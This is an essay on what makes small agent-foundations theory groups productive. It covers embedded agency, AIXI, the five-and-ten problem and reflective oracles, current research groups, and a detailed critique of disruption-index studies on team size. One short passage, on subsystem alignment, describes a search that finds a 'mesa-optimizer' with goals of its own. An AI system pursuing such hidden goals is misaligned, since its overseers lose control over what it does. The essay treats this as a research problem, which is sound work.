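# What makes small foundational theory groups productive, and what this implies for agent foundations

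## What agent foundations is and what a foundational theory group produces

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the research effort to make advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers look for precise definitions and theorems about agents (systems that pursue goals) and their beliefs, desires and decisions. They hope that a good enough theory would let engineers reason about AI systems more capable than any they have built, as civil engineers can reason about a bridge before building it. The field is tiny, and for years its centre was a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a count of safety organisations, lists ten full-time staff for that work and gives 2024 as its last year.

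One question leads into nearly all of the research: how can a system reason about a world that contains the system itself?

### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the question through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and his mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and playing well means finding the input with the best output. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no controller, and her decision is itself part of the world. Her brain is smaller than the world it has to model and is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can damage it, copy it or predict it.

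Standard decision theory is a theory of Alexei. It tells the agent to list the available actions, work out what each would lead to, and take the one with the highest score. The most complete version is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a generally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. At step *k*, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

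The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a hypothesis about how the world works, written as a program that outputs the observations *o* and rewards *r* when given the agent's actions *a*. A program of length ℓ(*q*) gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so every extra bit halves its weight and simple worlds count most. AIXI adds up the rewards until the final step *m*, averages them over what the world might send back, and picks the best action at every step. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in any world that a computer could simulate.

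But no computer can run AIXI, so no program *q* can contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among many agents, points out that if two AIXI agents share a world, the true environment of each includes the other, which none of its hypotheses covers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats its own policy as fixed, something that no event in the environment can overwrite. But a robot that drops a hammer on its own processor may no longer follow its policy.

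Demski and Garrabrant accept that nobody meant to run AIXI. They argue that an idealisation helps when the real thing is a rough version of it, whereas an embedded agent (one that is part of its environment, like Emmy) faces problems of a different kind. This is their response to the objection that every theory idealises. They may be right, but Wyeth and Hutter remark that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct way of embedding AIXI fails. When Wyeth and Hutter worked through it, they got some positive results along with the negative ones.

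A choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill shows what "a different kind" means. An agent knows its own source code and the code of a simple universe that pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

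That looks foolproof. Now let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose *P* has a proof. Then the agent will find it and take the five. It gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition always counts as true, and the agent did not take the ten. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the agent can prove that much about itself. Here Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, comes in. With □ standing for "is provable", it reads

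$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

If the system can prove that *P* is true whenever *P* has a proof, then the system can prove *P*. So *P* has a proof, and an agent with enough time to search always takes the five.

Ordinary probability does no better, because an agent that is certain it won't take an action gives that action probability zero, and working out what the action would lead to then means dividing zero by zero. Making the agent act at random now and then gives it real data on the options it neglects, but the data can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is a superb judge of character. A single theft on a random whim might be profitable, but being the sort of person who steals would not be, because the interviewer would notice.

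Demski and Garrabrant sort the open problems into four categories, which they stress are facets of one problem. *Decision theory* covers the five-and-ten problem and the question of what an agent should do when the world contains copies or good predictors of it. *Embedded world-models* concerns how an agent can reason about a world larger than itself. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but an embedded agent cannot represent even one world completely, so the true world was never on its list. *Robust delegation* concerns an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself and needs some reason to trust it. *Subsystem alignment* concerns the agent's own parts, since a search powerful enough to find good problem-solvers may find one with its own goals.

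### What the research yields, and when it counts as productive

A foundational theory group is a standing team whose main output is new concepts, definitions and theorems for a field that lacks agreed ones. Its first product is often a better question, such as the five-and-ten problem. That problem shows that even an agent with perfect knowledge of itself and its world might choose a five-dollar bill over a ten-dollar one, which gives researchers a test that any proposed theory of choice could fail.

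Definitions come next. A "mesa-optimizer", for instance, is an optimizer that another optimizer's search finds, whether or not the programmers wanted one. Definitions let people prove theorems. An existing theorem shows that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk by Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow at the small research group Dovetail, on extending this theorem to non-deterministic agents and to worlds they can only partly observe.

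Some theorems show that an approach cannot work. Suppose a program of length *L* has printed only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Demski and Garrabrant show that in the worst case, the time someone must watch before being sure the 0 will never come grows faster than any computable function of *L*. Averaging over all programs of that length doesn't help. Testing alone therefore can't establish with certainty that arbitrary code can be trusted.

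Experimental groups instead produce predictions that experiments can test. Simplex, a team that studies the internal structure of neural networks, trained transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. Its theory predicted that the networks' internal activations would form particular geometric shapes, some of them fractals. They did, according to *Research Scientist*, a Simplex job notice that summarizes the group's results. If the shapes had been different, everyone could have seen that the prediction was wrong.

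A new definition can't be verified the way a proof can. People or computers can check a proof line by line, but this shows only that the conclusion follows from the definitions, not that the definition of "agent" or "goal" captures the concept people cared about. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* concedes that its problems lack well-defined success criteria, and describes the job as finding definitions that people will come to agree on.

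Researchers test a definition on small cases where the right answer seems clear from outside. One such case is a card game. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is, and Bob is scored so that it is best for him to be honest. Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing, the best possible result for that draw. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. She then loses nothing half the time and a dollar the other half, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

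Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Such an agent keeps the card hidden, so the theory passes that test. The theory also works well in worlds that contain copies of the agent. But it assumes an earlier self that could foresee every situation, and an agent smaller than its world has no such self, so the theory fails in the case that matters most here. None of these conclusions rests on a measurement. The cases came largely from the same circle of people as the theories, so there is reason for some caution about how much passing them proves.

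A foundational theory group is *productive* when it develops concepts that other people later use to settle questions they could not settle before. An impossibility proof qualifies if it lets others stop trying something. Coining a term that becomes fashionable is not enough if nobody uses it to settle a question.

Reflective oracles are a fair example. Game theorists had long wanted a class of hypotheses rich enough to include the agents that reason with it, and they call the problem of finding one the grain of truth problem. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano defined the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the device. A year later Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used it to solve the problem formally. The example only partly meets the strict standard, since two of the three people who defined the concept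 also helped apply it.

Paper counts don't show whether anybody can now answer a question they couldn't answer before, and the counts available for agent foundations are also unreliable. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the whole field, lists ten outputs for agent foundations and 44 for sparse coding, an experimental method that breaks a neural network's activity into interpretable pieces. A funder who relied on these totals would conclude that sparse coding is four times as productive. But the ten include a retrospective on a fellowship programme. Under natural abstractions, a neighbouring heading, the survey counts both Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called Condensation, and Demski's post of the same name. A companion web page, *Theory*, labels all such items as papers.

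### Who does this work in late 2026

The newest team is at Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as its five members. They intend to continue in the spirit of the old MIRI team. They are currently developing a theory of concepts that builds on Condensation, studying trust and legitimacy, and looking for better foundations for game theory. More experienced researchers are due to join soon, and interns and junior researchers later. Money is not Resolution's immediate constraint. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

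Dovetail is much smaller and its funding is less secure. Alex Altair, who leads it with Alfred Harwood, said in a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) that it had two staff that year. A grant from ARIA, a British government research agency, then paid for more people. Dovetail (2026) advertised for fellows to join a group of roughly four to six under the two leaders, working remotely on pure mathematics for ten weeks. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) forwarded the notice to its students in April. The fellowships had to end by mid-August and any extension depended on further funding, so the group may well have shrunk back towards its two leaders by the winter.

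Two other theory groups, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Simplex, often appear in the same lists, although they study neural networks more than agents in general. ARC wants to explain mechanistically why a trained network behaves as it does, then use the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano announced in 2026 that he was back as executive director, that Jacob Hilton was staying on as vice-president of research, and that rapid growth was likely. ARC has also opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its methods for estimating what random networks will output. Agent foundations in the narrow sense has no comparable public measure of progress. Simplex belongs to the Astera Institute, a privately endowed research organisation in California, where it leads the safety part of a programme on brains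 and AI. It also has a second team in London, and Astera lists Adam Shai and Paul Riechers as its co-leads. Simplex has an entire team looking for cases where its own theory fails.

The rest work alone or in very small groups. John Wentworth and David Lorell write together on natural latents, an attempt to say when two minds with different concepts can still understand each other. The 2025 survey estimates that about three people work full-time on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems. It gives a range of one to ten people each for natural abstractions and the study of agents that modify themselves.

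### Curiosity or named problems

These researchers disagree about where their questions should come from. Altair and the LessWrong forum user aysja think the work should follow curiosity about what agents are. Thomas Kwa, another safety researcher, thinks it should start from specific alignment problems.

Demski and Garrabrant argue for curiosity as a motive. The present concepts of agency seem to be the wrong ones, they write, because they carry over so badly to embedded agents, and people who build powerful optimizers with confused concepts are in a bad position. Tying each puzzle to a particular accident would misrepresent this reason for working on it, since nobody expects a future AI system to cause a disaster because it is bad at counterfactuals. They also argue that a researcher looking for practical payoff is tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach some closure, while a curious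 one goes back and checks them. Gillen has the same worry and wants his team to keep both curiosity and practical payoff as motives.

Curiosity alone, however, gives researchers no reason to stop. Mathematics can supply interesting questions about agents forever, and most of them will have no bearing on whether an AI system is safe. Time pressure makes this a bigger problem. Gillen thinks his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he ranks efforts to delay it above technical research. In his plan for ARC, Christiano instead starts from a specific danger. He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and asks what tool would help in that case. He gives ARC only about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, but he also thinks that if the bet is a bad one,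 ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

Much depends on whether today's concepts are good enough to state the problems. If they aren't, a list of problems inherits their defects, and solving everything on it could leave the real difficulty untouched. If they are, following curiosity mostly just takes longer. The record doesn't settle this, but it suggests that motive matters less at the start than the argument implies. MIRI's earlier research agenda, by Nate Soares and Fallenstein, presented its problems as things worth understanding in order to align AI. Demski and Garrabrant presented theirs as a mystery about how the universe works, yet they call the result largely a reworking of the earlier list. Altair's own group also names formalising arguments about extinction risk as one of its main bets. The difference in motive probably matters later, when a line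 of work has gone two years without a result and someone has to decide whether to drop it.

Whoever founds or funds such a group has to make several decisions before any result can guide them. They have to decide how many people to start with. Resolution started with five, while Dovetail had two in 2024. They also have to decide whom to choose. Newcomers to Dovetail who can already do graduate-level mathematics take about six weeks to see how the concepts apply to the problems. Someone has to keep the group working on those problems, and it isn't obvious whether that person must also do research. The money has to last long enough, and Dovetail found ten weeks too short for a big result. The funder has to decide what counts as progress in the years before outsiders have used any of the group's concepts. The group must also choose how much of the work to give to AI systems. Gillen says he joined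 Resolution partly for the chance to speed up research with AI, though he is not sure how much it will help.

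## Reading the statistics on team size and disruption

People deciding how large a theory group should be will probably hear that small teams disrupt science and large teams develop it. This claim comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), and people still repeat it as settled. The Northwestern Innovation Institute's November 2026 announcement, *Northwestern’s Dashun Wang Receives 2026 Lagrange Prize*, lists it among the patterns Wang has uncovered. A month earlier, two Princeton researchers had reported the opposite. Both sides used tens of millions of papers, so chance explains little of the difference. They disagree about how to measure disruption, and readers can follow most of the disagreement by doing simple arithmetic by hand.

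### The disruption index, worked by hand

The disruption index scores a paper by looking at the later papers that cite it and at what else those papers cite. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it in 2017 for patents. The thought behind it is that when a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors cite it and stop citing them, whereas when a paper adds to its predecessors' work, later authors cite both. The formula is

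$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 (every later paper that cites the paper also cites at least one of its references) to +1 (no later paper cites any of its references).

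Wu and his co-authors illustrate the disruption score with two famous physics papers that have about the same number of citations. A 1987 paper introduced self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems drift towards a tipping point without anyone tuning them. Most papers that cite it don't also cite the earlier work it drew on, and it scores 0.86. A 1995 paper reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years before, in a gas of sodium atoms. Later authors nearly always cite Bose, Einstein or other forerunners alongside it, and it scores −0.58. The 1995 paper helped win a Nobel Prize, so a negative score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

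A hypothetical paper has two references, and ten later papers cite it. Four of those ten also cite one of its references, and the other six cite neither. Ten more papers cite one of the references but not the paper itself. Then $N_B$ is 4, $N_F$ is 6 and $N_R$ is 10, so the index is (6 − 4)/20 = 0.1, which makes the paper mildly disruptive.

Suppose a referee had asked for a fuller bibliography, and the paper had gained two more references of the same kind. Each has two citers of its own among the ten, and five other papers cite only that reference. Now $N_B$ is 8, $N_F$ is 2 and $N_R$ is 20. The index is (2 − 8)/30 = −0.2, so the paper now counts as developing, although its contribution hasn't changed.

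Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, get round this by scoring a paper against one reference at a time and averaging the results. With $R$ references, their one-reference disruption index is

$$D_1 = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \ldots + d_R}{R}, \qquad d_r = \frac{x_r - y_r}{x_r + y_r + z_r}$$

where $x_r$ later papers cite the paper but not reference $r$, $y_r$ cite both, and $z_r$ cite only the reference. In the invented case, eight of the ten citers ignore any given reference, two cite it, and five outside papers cite it by itself. That gives (8 − 2)/15 = 0.4, whether the list has two references or four.

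In real reference lists, four references on the same subject tend to share their citers, so an extra one usually lowers the original index less than it does here. But the effect is in the same direction, and if big teams write longer reference lists than small ones, the index could make their work look less disruptive even when it is equally disruptive.

### The 2019 result

Wu and colleagues assembled more than 65 million papers, US patents and software projects. Their main result for papers covers 24 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014 that had at least one citation. Among these, 8.6 percent of solo papers ranked in the most disruptive 5 percent, compared with only 1.4 percent of papers with ten authors. Both shares would be 5 percent if team size made no difference. But ten-person teams were 50 percent more likely to write a highly cited paper.

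The index tracks a distinction scientists recognise. Twenty scholars from various fields, after seeing the two physics papers as examples, nominated 190 papers as either disruptive or developing. The index ranked a paper nominated as disruptive above one nominated as developing about 83 percent of the time.

Three of the study's checks are relevant to a theory group. The first tests whether the people who write in small teams are just different from those who write in large ones. Wu and his co-authors compared papers by the same scientist, written in teams of different sizes, across 38 million scientists. Disruption still fell as teams grew. This is a good check, but it doesn't rule out that scientists pursue their odd ideas alone and bring the routine ones to the lab, which would produce the whole pattern even if team size had no effect.

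The second check was for whether small teams might look disruptive because theorists work in small teams. The study took 4,258 papers from an online preprint server and treated the 1,502 without figures as theoretical. Disruption fell as team size grew, both among these papers and among those with figures. The test is crude because many theorists draw diagrams, and 1,502 papers is a small fraction of 24 million. The study also found that "theory" and "model" are more common in the titles of developing papers, while "technique", "device" and "tool" are more common in those of disruptive papers.

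Third, the pattern held in about 90 percent of disciplines but failed consistently in engineering and computer science. Wu and his co-authors point out that these fields publish mainly at conferences, which their database doesn't index, so missing data may well be the reason. Still, computer science is one of the fields closest to agent foundations, and the finding is either false or untested there.

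Small teams also built on older and less popular work. Their papers took longer to gather citations, a delay that became important later in the dispute.

### Reference lists get longer, and small teams wait longer

The first sustained criticism concerned reference lists. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) pointed out that the number of links in the scientific citation network grows by about 5 percent a year and so doubles in under fourteen years. This growth, which they call citation inflation, comes partly from the rising number of papers and partly from longer reference lists. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

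To see what this does to the index, divide the top and bottom of the formula by the paper's own citations:

$$D = \frac{(N_F - N_B)/(N_F + N_B)}{1 + N_R/(N_F + N_B)}$$

The numerator lies between −1 and 1. The denominator has no upper limit, because $N_R$ grows with every paper that cites anything on the reference list. A long reference list, or a single very famous reference, therefore pulls the score towards zero regardless of what the paper achieved. Petersen and his co-authors object to an earlier study's comparison of two landmark genetics papers. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017. But the first has 2 authors and 6 references, while the second has more than 200 authors and 452 references, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the science.

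Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found something close to a natural experiment, although authors chose which format to use. Between 2011 and 2015, the journal *PNAS* offered a longer, online-only format. The long articles averaged 57 references against 41 for the rest, but were similar in citations and team size. Across 18,644 articles, the long ones scored closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the entire gap. The test ignored whether scores were positive or negative, so it confirms that longer reference lists push scores toward zero but can't show whether they also shift papers from "disruptive" to "developing".

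Once the statistics allow for all this, the measured effect of team size is small. In the 2023 paper, which used 3 million articles, going from 5 references to 50 lowered the index by about 0.06, while going from one author to ten raised it by about 0.01. In the 2024 paper, which used 7.8 million, the difference between 2 authors and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. Petersen and colleagues call this noise. They also complain that the 2019 study reported mostly percentiles. Scores are so tightly clustered around zero that a trivial change in the index can move a paper past a great many others, which makes a slight slope look steep. The complaint is fair about the size of the effect, but percentiles don't explain its direction, because Wu and his co-authors also found a decline when they ran their regressions on the raw scores.

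Petersen's team had counted only the citations that arrive within five years. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) reran the same model on papers from different years, with the same controls for reference count and citation count. With five years of citations, they reproduced the advantage for large teams. The advantage reversed at about ten years, and with twenty or twenty-five years of citations small teams were ahead again.

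Papers from 1995 might differ from papers from 2015 in many ways, so they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 twice, after five years and after twenty. The result reversed in the same way. This is the best evidence in favor of small teams, since only the time allowed for citations changed between the two calculations. It fits the earlier finding that small teams wait longer for recognition, which also makes it harder to review a group after three years.

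Larger teams can appear more or less disruptive depending on the model. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) ran 320 models, covering every combination of the choices on which the two camps had differed: which version of the index to use, how long to wait for citations, what to control for, and whether to compare authors with themselves. The sample was 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 with complete reference data, nearly all in natural science and medicine. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of the models and significantly more disruptive in 38.

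They then excluded the models they considered indefensible, which were those that measured disruption only five years after publication, left out citation counts, or did not compare each author's papers with one another. Of the 60 remaining models, 58 showed small teams to be significantly more disruptive, and none showed this for large teams.

So the 2019 paper was right about the direction of the effect, at least on these data, but the effect is tiny. The difference between a team of two and a team of seven is about 5 percent of a standard deviation in the average model, and about 8 percent in the model with the largest effect. By comparison, the difference between a typical author and one who just makes the most disruptive tenth was 30 percent of a standard deviation. Leibel and Bornmann doubt that a team-size effect this small matters to science policy.

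They deliberately left open whether the statistics should hold the number of references equal, and nearly all later results have depended on that choice. Their example is the 2005 paper that introduced the h-index, a well-known measure of a scientist's output, which had only six references. Someone with a new idea may have little to cite. If that is common, a short reference list is part of how small teams disrupt, and holding the count equal removes some of the effect being measured. But big teams may cite more out of habit, or because more authors want their own papers mentioned, in which case the count must be held equal to avoid a spurious effect. Citation data isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so half of the sixty models hold the reference count equal and half don't.

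One estimate suggests that whether to control for reference count may matter less than the debate over it implies. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) splits the link between team size and disruption into a part that runs through the reference count and a part that doesn't. The first part is only 0.0007 of a total of 0.0203, or about 3 percent.

### Huang and Xie reverse the slope

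Huang and Xie think the reference count explains most of it. They analysed 47,134,871 papers, each with at least five references and one citation. The average score drops steeply as the reference list grows, turns negative at about 11 references and levels off near 30. To see how much of that drop is mechanical, they randomly reassigned which papers cited which, keeping each paper's number of references and citations roughly the same. About 85 percent of the drop remained, even though the shuffled citations carry no information about disruption.

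They then randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until each team size had the same spread of reference counts as solo papers, and recalculated the original index. They used papers from before 1990, so that a full 30 years of citations could be observed, and counted citations over 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years and without limit. In every window, disruption fell with team size before the deletions and rose with it afterwards.

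With this method, waiting longer no longer brings the small-team advantage back. That counts against the 2025 reply but doesn't seem to answer it completely, because Lin's team also held the reference count equal, using a different method, regression, and found small teams ahead after twenty years.

There are at least two possible reasons. First, deleting a reference doesn't remove a paper's dependence on the earlier work. In the invented example, deleting two of four references raises the score from −0.2 to 0.1. If one of those two was the discovery the paper built on, later papers that cited both the paper and the discovery now count as evidence that the paper broke with the past. Only the larger teams' papers lose references, because the solo papers are the standard and keep their full lists. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores mechanically and changes which predecessors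 remain, and they describe the exercise as a diagnostic. Second, the regressions compared papers with equal numbers of citations, while the deletion exercise lets citation counts vary.

A table in their supplement also complicates the premise that larger teams cite more. In every decade, solo papers have longer reference lists on average than papers by teams of any size from two to five. In the 2010s the solo average was 35.8, against 34.7 to 35.4 for those teams. The premise does hold for big teams. It also holds in another sense, because a larger share of solo papers have very short lists, and the index is highest for papers with very short lists. But among papers with one to five authors, which include most theory papers, the link between team size and number of references is less clear than the premise suggests.

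Their second step replaces the index with the one-reference version. Average disruption then rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors, and it rises in all four broad domains of science they examined and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They report a standard deviation of 0.152 across individual papers, which would make the rise about 0.4 standard deviations, several times larger than any effect in the earlier dispute. However, a note in the supplement gives the same rise as 0.019, a third of the figure in the main text, with no explanation of the difference.

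Huang and Xie argue that the new score is more trustworthy than the old one because it recognises breakthroughs. They collected six sets of papers that experts had honoured and measured how often a random paper from each set outscores a random ordinary paper. The result would be 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

| Recognised papers | Papers scored | Original index | One-reference index | Reference count alone |
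|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The new score performs best on every set, by a wide margin. On two of the sets, the original index does worse than chance. The last column shows that the new score isn't just a measure of reference list length.

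### The one-reference score also rewards popularity

There is another candidate for what the new score might be in disguise, and that is fame. For a paper with $N$ citations, of which $a$ come from papers that also cite a given reference, while $b$ other papers cite only the reference, the score against that reference works out as

$$d = \frac{N - 2a}{N + b}$$

Suppose the invented paper had four times as many citers, 40 in all, and nothing else about its reception changed. A fifth of the citers would still cite any given reference, and five other papers would still cite each reference without citing the invented paper.

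| Invented paper | Original index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 citers, 2 references | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10 citers, 4 references | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40 citers, 2 references | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 40 citers, 4 references | −0.40 | 0.53 |

More citations push the original index further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. They raise the one-reference index as long as fewer than half of the citing papers also cite that reference, which is true for most references of a well-known paper. The one-reference index therefore still depends on how often a paper is cited, although it no longer depends on the paper's reference list.

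Large teams collect more citations. In Huang and Xie's supplement, 39 percent of otherwise usable solo papers had no recorded citations, compared with 14.5 percent of papers with ten or more authors. Papers that win Nobel Prizes are also very well cited. So a score that partly measures popularity would rise with team size and do very well on all six sets, even if large teams were no more disruptive than small ones.

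Their supplement doesn't answer this. It repeats the main result for different fields, decades and citation windows, and tests reference count as a rival explanation. It doesn't test the paper's own citation count on the six sets, or compare small and large teams whose papers are equally cited. Either calculation would be easy with the data they have. They could reply that popularity is part of disruption, since a paper with 40 citers has in some sense eclipsed a reference that attracts only five other citers. That's a reasonable view, but it brings the score much closer to a measure of impact, and nobody disputes that large teams have more impact.

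Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, criticizing the same weakness with a different argument. The score against a reference is negative only if more than half of the paper's citers also cite that reference. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can therefore never produce a negative score, however closely the paper follows it. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones. The obscure works score close to +1 almost automatically, and in a plain average they outweigh the few references that matter.

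The sodium paper is an example. Another team had produced the first such condensate, in rubidium, some months before it appeared. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, its obvious predecessor, but +0.89 and +0.96 against two older papers on how to trap atoms. Its average over the whole reference list is +0.61, even though it is one of the standard examples of a developing paper. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, the original index classes 107 as developing, and the one-reference index gives 106 of those a positive score.

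Lin and colleagues also examined the new score's success with prize papers. On their Nobel sample, the original index scores 0.78 and the one-reference index 0.97. Dropping the minus signs from the original index, so that a paper counts as outstanding for being far from zero in either direction, raises its score to 0.89. More than half of the new score's advantage thus comes from not separating kinds of breakthrough, even though the disruption index was created to distinguish them. Huang and Xie define a second version of their score that gives heavily cited references more weight, which might meet this objection, but all their reported results use the plain average.

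The reply has a weakness too, because its main evidence doesn't control for citation count. In its analysis of 9.4 million articles, larger teams land more often in the most developing 5 percent among papers with the same number of references (it shows 20, 30 and 40). But as the table of invented papers shows, popularity alone can take a developing paper from −0.2 to −0.4, so the higher citation counts of large teams' papers would also put more of them in that 5 percent. Lin and her co-authors also report no consistent relation between the original index and the number of references, whereas Huang and Xie, using the same database, show the index falling steeply as the reference list gets longer. The two teams selected their papers differently, but neither has shown that this explains the contradiction.

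Data on prize-winning papers can't settle the question alone either. Huang and Xie report that Nobel-winning papers average 6.45 authors, against 2.22 for comparable papers. In the 2019 study, disruptive small-team papers were nearly three times as common among Nobel winners as in the control group. Both findings can be true if a few very large collaborations raise the average.

For now, the sixty models from 2025 are the most useful guide, because they hold citation counts equal and allow for both views of reference lists. They suggest that small teams do have an advantage on that index, but that it is too small to plan around. That judgement will have to change if the rise Huang and Xie report still appears when equally cited papers are compared.

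### From authors per paper to people in a group

None of these studies shows that changing the size of a team changes what it discovers. Huang and Xie acknowledge this about their own result. Wu and his colleagues made a stronger claim in 2019, writing that most of the difference seems to follow from team size itself, but comparing the same scientist's work on teams of different sizes can't rule out that people choose the team to suit the idea. Leibel and Bornmann add that small teams may be more common in countries or institutions that tolerate risk. To measure the effect of team size, someone would have to assign scientists to teams at random and wait ten years or more.

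Even a proven effect would not show how many people a group should employ, because "team size" in all of this work means the number of names on a paper. MIRI's agent foundations team had as many as ten full-time staff by one count, yet *Embedded Agency* has two authors, and three people defined the reflective oracle. These count as teams of two and three. A standing group of five could publish only solo papers, and two coauthors at different universities count as a team of two. The 2019 paper is therefore not evidence for hiring four people instead of eight. At most, if its finding is right, it suggests that members should feel free to write alone or in pairs, which costs nothing.

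The data also miss much of what such a group writes, because the 2019 study covers journal articles and a good deal of agent foundations appears as forum posts. The index is also unstable in a field this small. A paper cited by three others, none of which cites its references, gets the maximum score of 1 if no other paper cites those references either. A fourth citing paper that also cites one of the references cuts the score to 0.5.

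A theory group also shouldn't aim for a high disruption score if its job is to give other people concepts that settle their questions. Anyone who builds on the reflective-oracle solution to the grain of truth problem has good reason to cite the older game theory that posed the problem as well, and every such citation lowers the paper's score.

One 2019 finding aimed at funders deserves the same caution. Among 477,702 papers that acknowledged money from large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and his co-authors suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write safe proposals in anticipation, or that funded teams may feel bound to deliver what they promised. All three explanations are plausible, and a funder might want to guard against these problems whether or not the finding is right. But the finding relies on the original disruption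 index with no allowance for reference lists. Studies of flat and remote teams do too, so the dispute over the index also applies to them.

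## Learning from earlier theory groups, including those that faded

Histories are more useful than citation statistics to anyone running a standing group, because historians can read the letters in which founders asked for money, reviewers complained and directors tried to hire people. Deciding which groups to read about is difficult.

Most people begin with the famous groups, which invites selection bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases chosen because they succeeded. Suppose that ten of 100 theory groups succeed, and that 80 percent of both the successes and the failures eat lunch together. Anyone who visits only the successes will find that eight of the ten eat together, and may well conclude that shared lunches explain their success. Few people visit the failures, where they would find that 72 of the 90 eat together too.

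Four twentieth-century theory groups make a fairer test because they include less successful ones. Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen in the 1920s and the Cowles Commission in Chicago, under Jacob Marschak and Tjalling Koopmans, produced theory that physicists and economists still use. Nicolas Rashevsky's mathematical biology group, also in Chicago, and Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois had mixed success or were short-lived. Including these two removes only part of the bias toward successful groups, since both were interesting enough for historians to write about, and groups that produced nothing usually are not.

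### Copenhagen had an X-ray laboratory

Bohr's Institute for Theoretical Physics opened in 1921 after he lobbied for it. He defined its work to such an extent that its first forty years read much like his biography, according to the Niels Bohr Institute's *The establishment of an institute*.

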